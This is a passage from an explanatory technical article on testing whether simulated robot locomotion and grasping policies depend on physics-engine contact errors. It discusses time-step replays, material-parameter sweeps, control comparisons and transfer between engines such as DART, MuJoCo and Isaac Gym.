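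The other method is to compare short stretches of motion. Erez and colleagues computed a reference motion with time steps of 1/64 ms, restarted the simulation from points along it with longer time steps, and measured how far each short piece drifted from the reference. To test a policy this way, you would save the state just before each landing and run only that landing with the original time step and a shorter one. If the foot leaves at 2.5 m/s with the original time step and at 2.0 m/s with the shorter one, the difference comes from the simulator and not from a later change in the gait.

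*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) presents SimuGuard, a tool that replays robot benchmark episodes exactly, then changes one setting at a time. The setting can be the mass of an object, the number of solver iterations, PhysX's cap on push-out velocity or the time constant of MuJoCo's contacts. SimuGuard can apply the change from the start of the episode, or only 0.1 s before the first suspicious contact so that everything earlier stays the same. The benchmark's own success check then scores the result.

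SimuGuard needs more than the saved motor commands to replay a run exactly. Some benchmark code alters the simulation between physics steps, and one success check used the commanded gripper opening, so SimuGuard has to restore such values too. Because its reruns use recorded commands, they test whether one success depended on a setting, but not how the policy would respond if that setting changed.

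A policy's performance can change with the time step even if the policy didn't exploit the old step. For example, a grip policy could improve with a shorter step because numerical error can make grasping harder. Erez and colleagues, who also developed MuJoCo, had a simulated hand grasp a capsule with fixed finger targets. The hand could hold the capsule in every engine they tested if the steps were short enough, but the longest step that worked ranged from 1/32 ms in Bullet to 16 ms in MuJoCo.

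The opposite result doesn't rule out dependence on a contact error either, because a hard floor that removes an overlap in one step can produce a false bounce at any time step size. To keep the floor the same when the time step changes, ODE users have to recalculate ERP and CFM, and MuJoCo users have to choose a time constant that refsafe won't alter at either step size.

### Changing the material

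A policy that performs equally well with shorter time steps may still depend on a floor that is too springy or too soft. Replaying it while varying stiffness and damping separately tests for this. If a walker slows down when only the damping increases, it probably used the rebound. If it falls when the floor gets stiffer at the same damping ratio, it probably relied on sinking in or on the longer contact time.

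The size of the change should come from measurements of real floors where possible. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tests humanoid policies on softer ground by setting MuJoCo's contact time constant to 0.1 s, five times the default. With the other settings at their defaults, a body with one contact point would rest about 5 mm deep in the ground and would sink nearly 4 cm if it landed at 1 m/s. The policies trained with the paper's method kept walking with every random seed. The test also added uneven terrain and changed the feet, so a fall wouldn't show which change caused it.

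Deformable feet can have the same effect as a soft floor. In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2018) trained a one-legged hopper with a rigid foot and then gave it a soft one. Policies from three standard training methods couldn't keep it moving forward without falling, even after some further training on the soft foot. This shows that the policies depended on the rigid foot in some way, but not that they exploited a fault in it.

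### Brittle or dependent?

A brittle policy, meaning one that only works close to the conditions it trained in, may fail after any change. A fall on a new floor therefore isn't enough to show that the policy exploited contact errors on the old one. Two comparisons help distinguish exploitation from brittleness.

A policy that fails under changed contact settings can be compared with one trained from the start under those settings, with the same reward and amount of training. If the second policy also fails, the new settings may make the task too hard. The quadruped trained on a soft floor fell on hard contact, but policies trained on hard contact did learn to walk there, so the task was still learnable.

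The other comparison changes something unrelated to contact, such as the trunk's mass or motor strength, by a similar amount. A 10% change in mass can affect the motion very differently from a 10% change in stiffness, so a fairer way to match them is to start from the same saved state, apply the same commands for a tenth of a second, and adjust the unrelated change until it moves the robot off its original path by as much as the contact change does.

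| Original policy, new contact | Control policy, new contact | Original policy, unrelated change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | It depends on the old contact |
| Fails | Works | Fails | It is brittle |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The new contact makes the task harder |
| Works | Works | Works | It doesn't need the property that changed |

Real results will be less tidy, and average reward is more informative than success or failure. Suppose a policy loses 60% of its reward on the new floor, but only 10% and 15% after similar changes in mass and motor strength. Contact is then the likely cause. If the policy loses about 60% in all three tests, we can conclude little from the floor result.

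### Moving to another engine

Testing a policy in a second engine changes the contact law and the solver together, so it can reveal a dependence that changing any single setting would miss. But it also changes many things unrelated to contact.

Yu and colleagues moved policies from DART to MuJoCo. Unlike MuJoCo, DART solves for contact forces that prevent overlap at the next step. MuJoCo also differs from DART in having soft joint limits and an option to add extra inertia at the joints. When Yu and colleagues started the same hopper from the same state in both engines and gave it identical random commands, it ended up in notably different places.

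They trained policies with PPO in DART while varying properties such as mass and friction, and compared four methods:

- a robust policy that had to cope with all the variations
- an adaptive policy that saw the last ten observations
- a policy with a separate program that estimated the robot's properties
- their own method, which trained one network to act differently for different stated properties

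With their own method, Yu and colleagues left the network unchanged in MuJoCo and searched for the input property values that earned the most reward, whether or not those values matched the real ones. They trained the policies from the other three methods further in MuJoCo, using the same amount of data. For reference, they also trained "oracle" policies directly in MuJoCo.

| Robot | Changes besides the engine | Result in MuJoCo |
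|---|---|---|
| Hopper | none | only the search method transferred well |
| Two-legged walker | 8 ms delay | the search and robust policies did about equally well, and better than the other two |
| Half-cheetah | 50 ms delay | the search and property-estimating methods did about equally well, and better than the other two |

The hopper provides the cleanest comparison because only the engine changed. When training varied just the foot's mass and the ground's restitution (bounciness), policies from all four methods failed to transfer to MuJoCo. When it also varied friction, the trunk's mass and joint strength, only the search method succeeded.

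The oracle policies are the control for these failures, so they show what MuJoCo's physics allowed. The search method also shows, as the oracle policies can't, that a network trained only in DART could hop in MuJoCo once it received different numbers for the robot's properties. This suggests that the other hoppers failed because their behavior was poorly tuned for MuJoCo, not because hopping depended on something that only DART supplied.

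The results don't show that any policy exploited a contact error. The policies were trained in DART, which tries to prevent overlap, so they had no soft contact to exploit during training. Moving them to MuJoCo also introduced all three differences between the engines at once. Yu and colleagues varied the hopper's ankle limits and the mass of one of the walker's feet, but they did this in MuJoCo, after the engine had already changed. Making the same changes in DART would test their effect without changing how contact is simulated.

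*∇Mimic* (2026) shows how easily an unrelated setting can look like a contact problem. Humanoid policies trained with InstantTrack scored 0.87 in their original simulator and 0.75 in another. Turning on collisions between the robot's own body parts in the original simulator also lowered the score to 0.75. Collision shapes accounted for only about 0.02, and the number of solver iterations had no measurable effect. When the paper's own policies ran in both simulators with matching robot models and settings, their final scores differed by at most 0.001.

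*SKooP* (2026) found a different cause of failure when it moved a legged robot from Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default. This value led to failure in MuJoCo, but none of the reported runs failed with a small positive value. Anyone who looked only at the failures might have blamed MuJoCo's contacts.

A better score in the second engine can also be misleading. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran one policy in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The robot's heading oscillated in Isaac Gym, and its feet slid in MuJoCo even when it stood still. Making MuJoCo's friction constraints stiffer reduced both the sliding and the error, but the paper attributes the lower error to unrealistic grip rather than a more robust policy.

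Some controllers still work when moved to a different simulator. In *GLoRI* (2026), a humanoid policy trained in Isaac Gym completed 97% of familiar motions and 94% of new ones in MuJoCo without further training. The motions included carrying a box and a chair. This is good evidence that the policy didn't depend on a contact error specific to Isaac Gym, but both simulators let objects overlap somewhat, so it could still rely on an error they share.

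In *LocoTest*, Giovanni and Yin moved a hand-designed walking controller from ODE to PhysX, Bullet and Vortex. A graduate student with no simulation experience did the work in under four weeks. The controller walked in all nine of its styles on every engine, although the gaits differed slightly. Its designers had built it to recover its balance, so it could tolerate contact differences that might make a less robust policy fall.

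The same controller was much less tolerant of longer time steps. It normally ran at 0.5 ms and fell once the step exceeded 0.9 ms in PhysX or 1.6 ms in ODE, well before the simulations became unstable. It calculated its motor torques once per physics step, so a longer step also made it react more slowly. Researchers who vary the time step without holding the control rate constant could mistake this slower reaction for dependence on a contact error.
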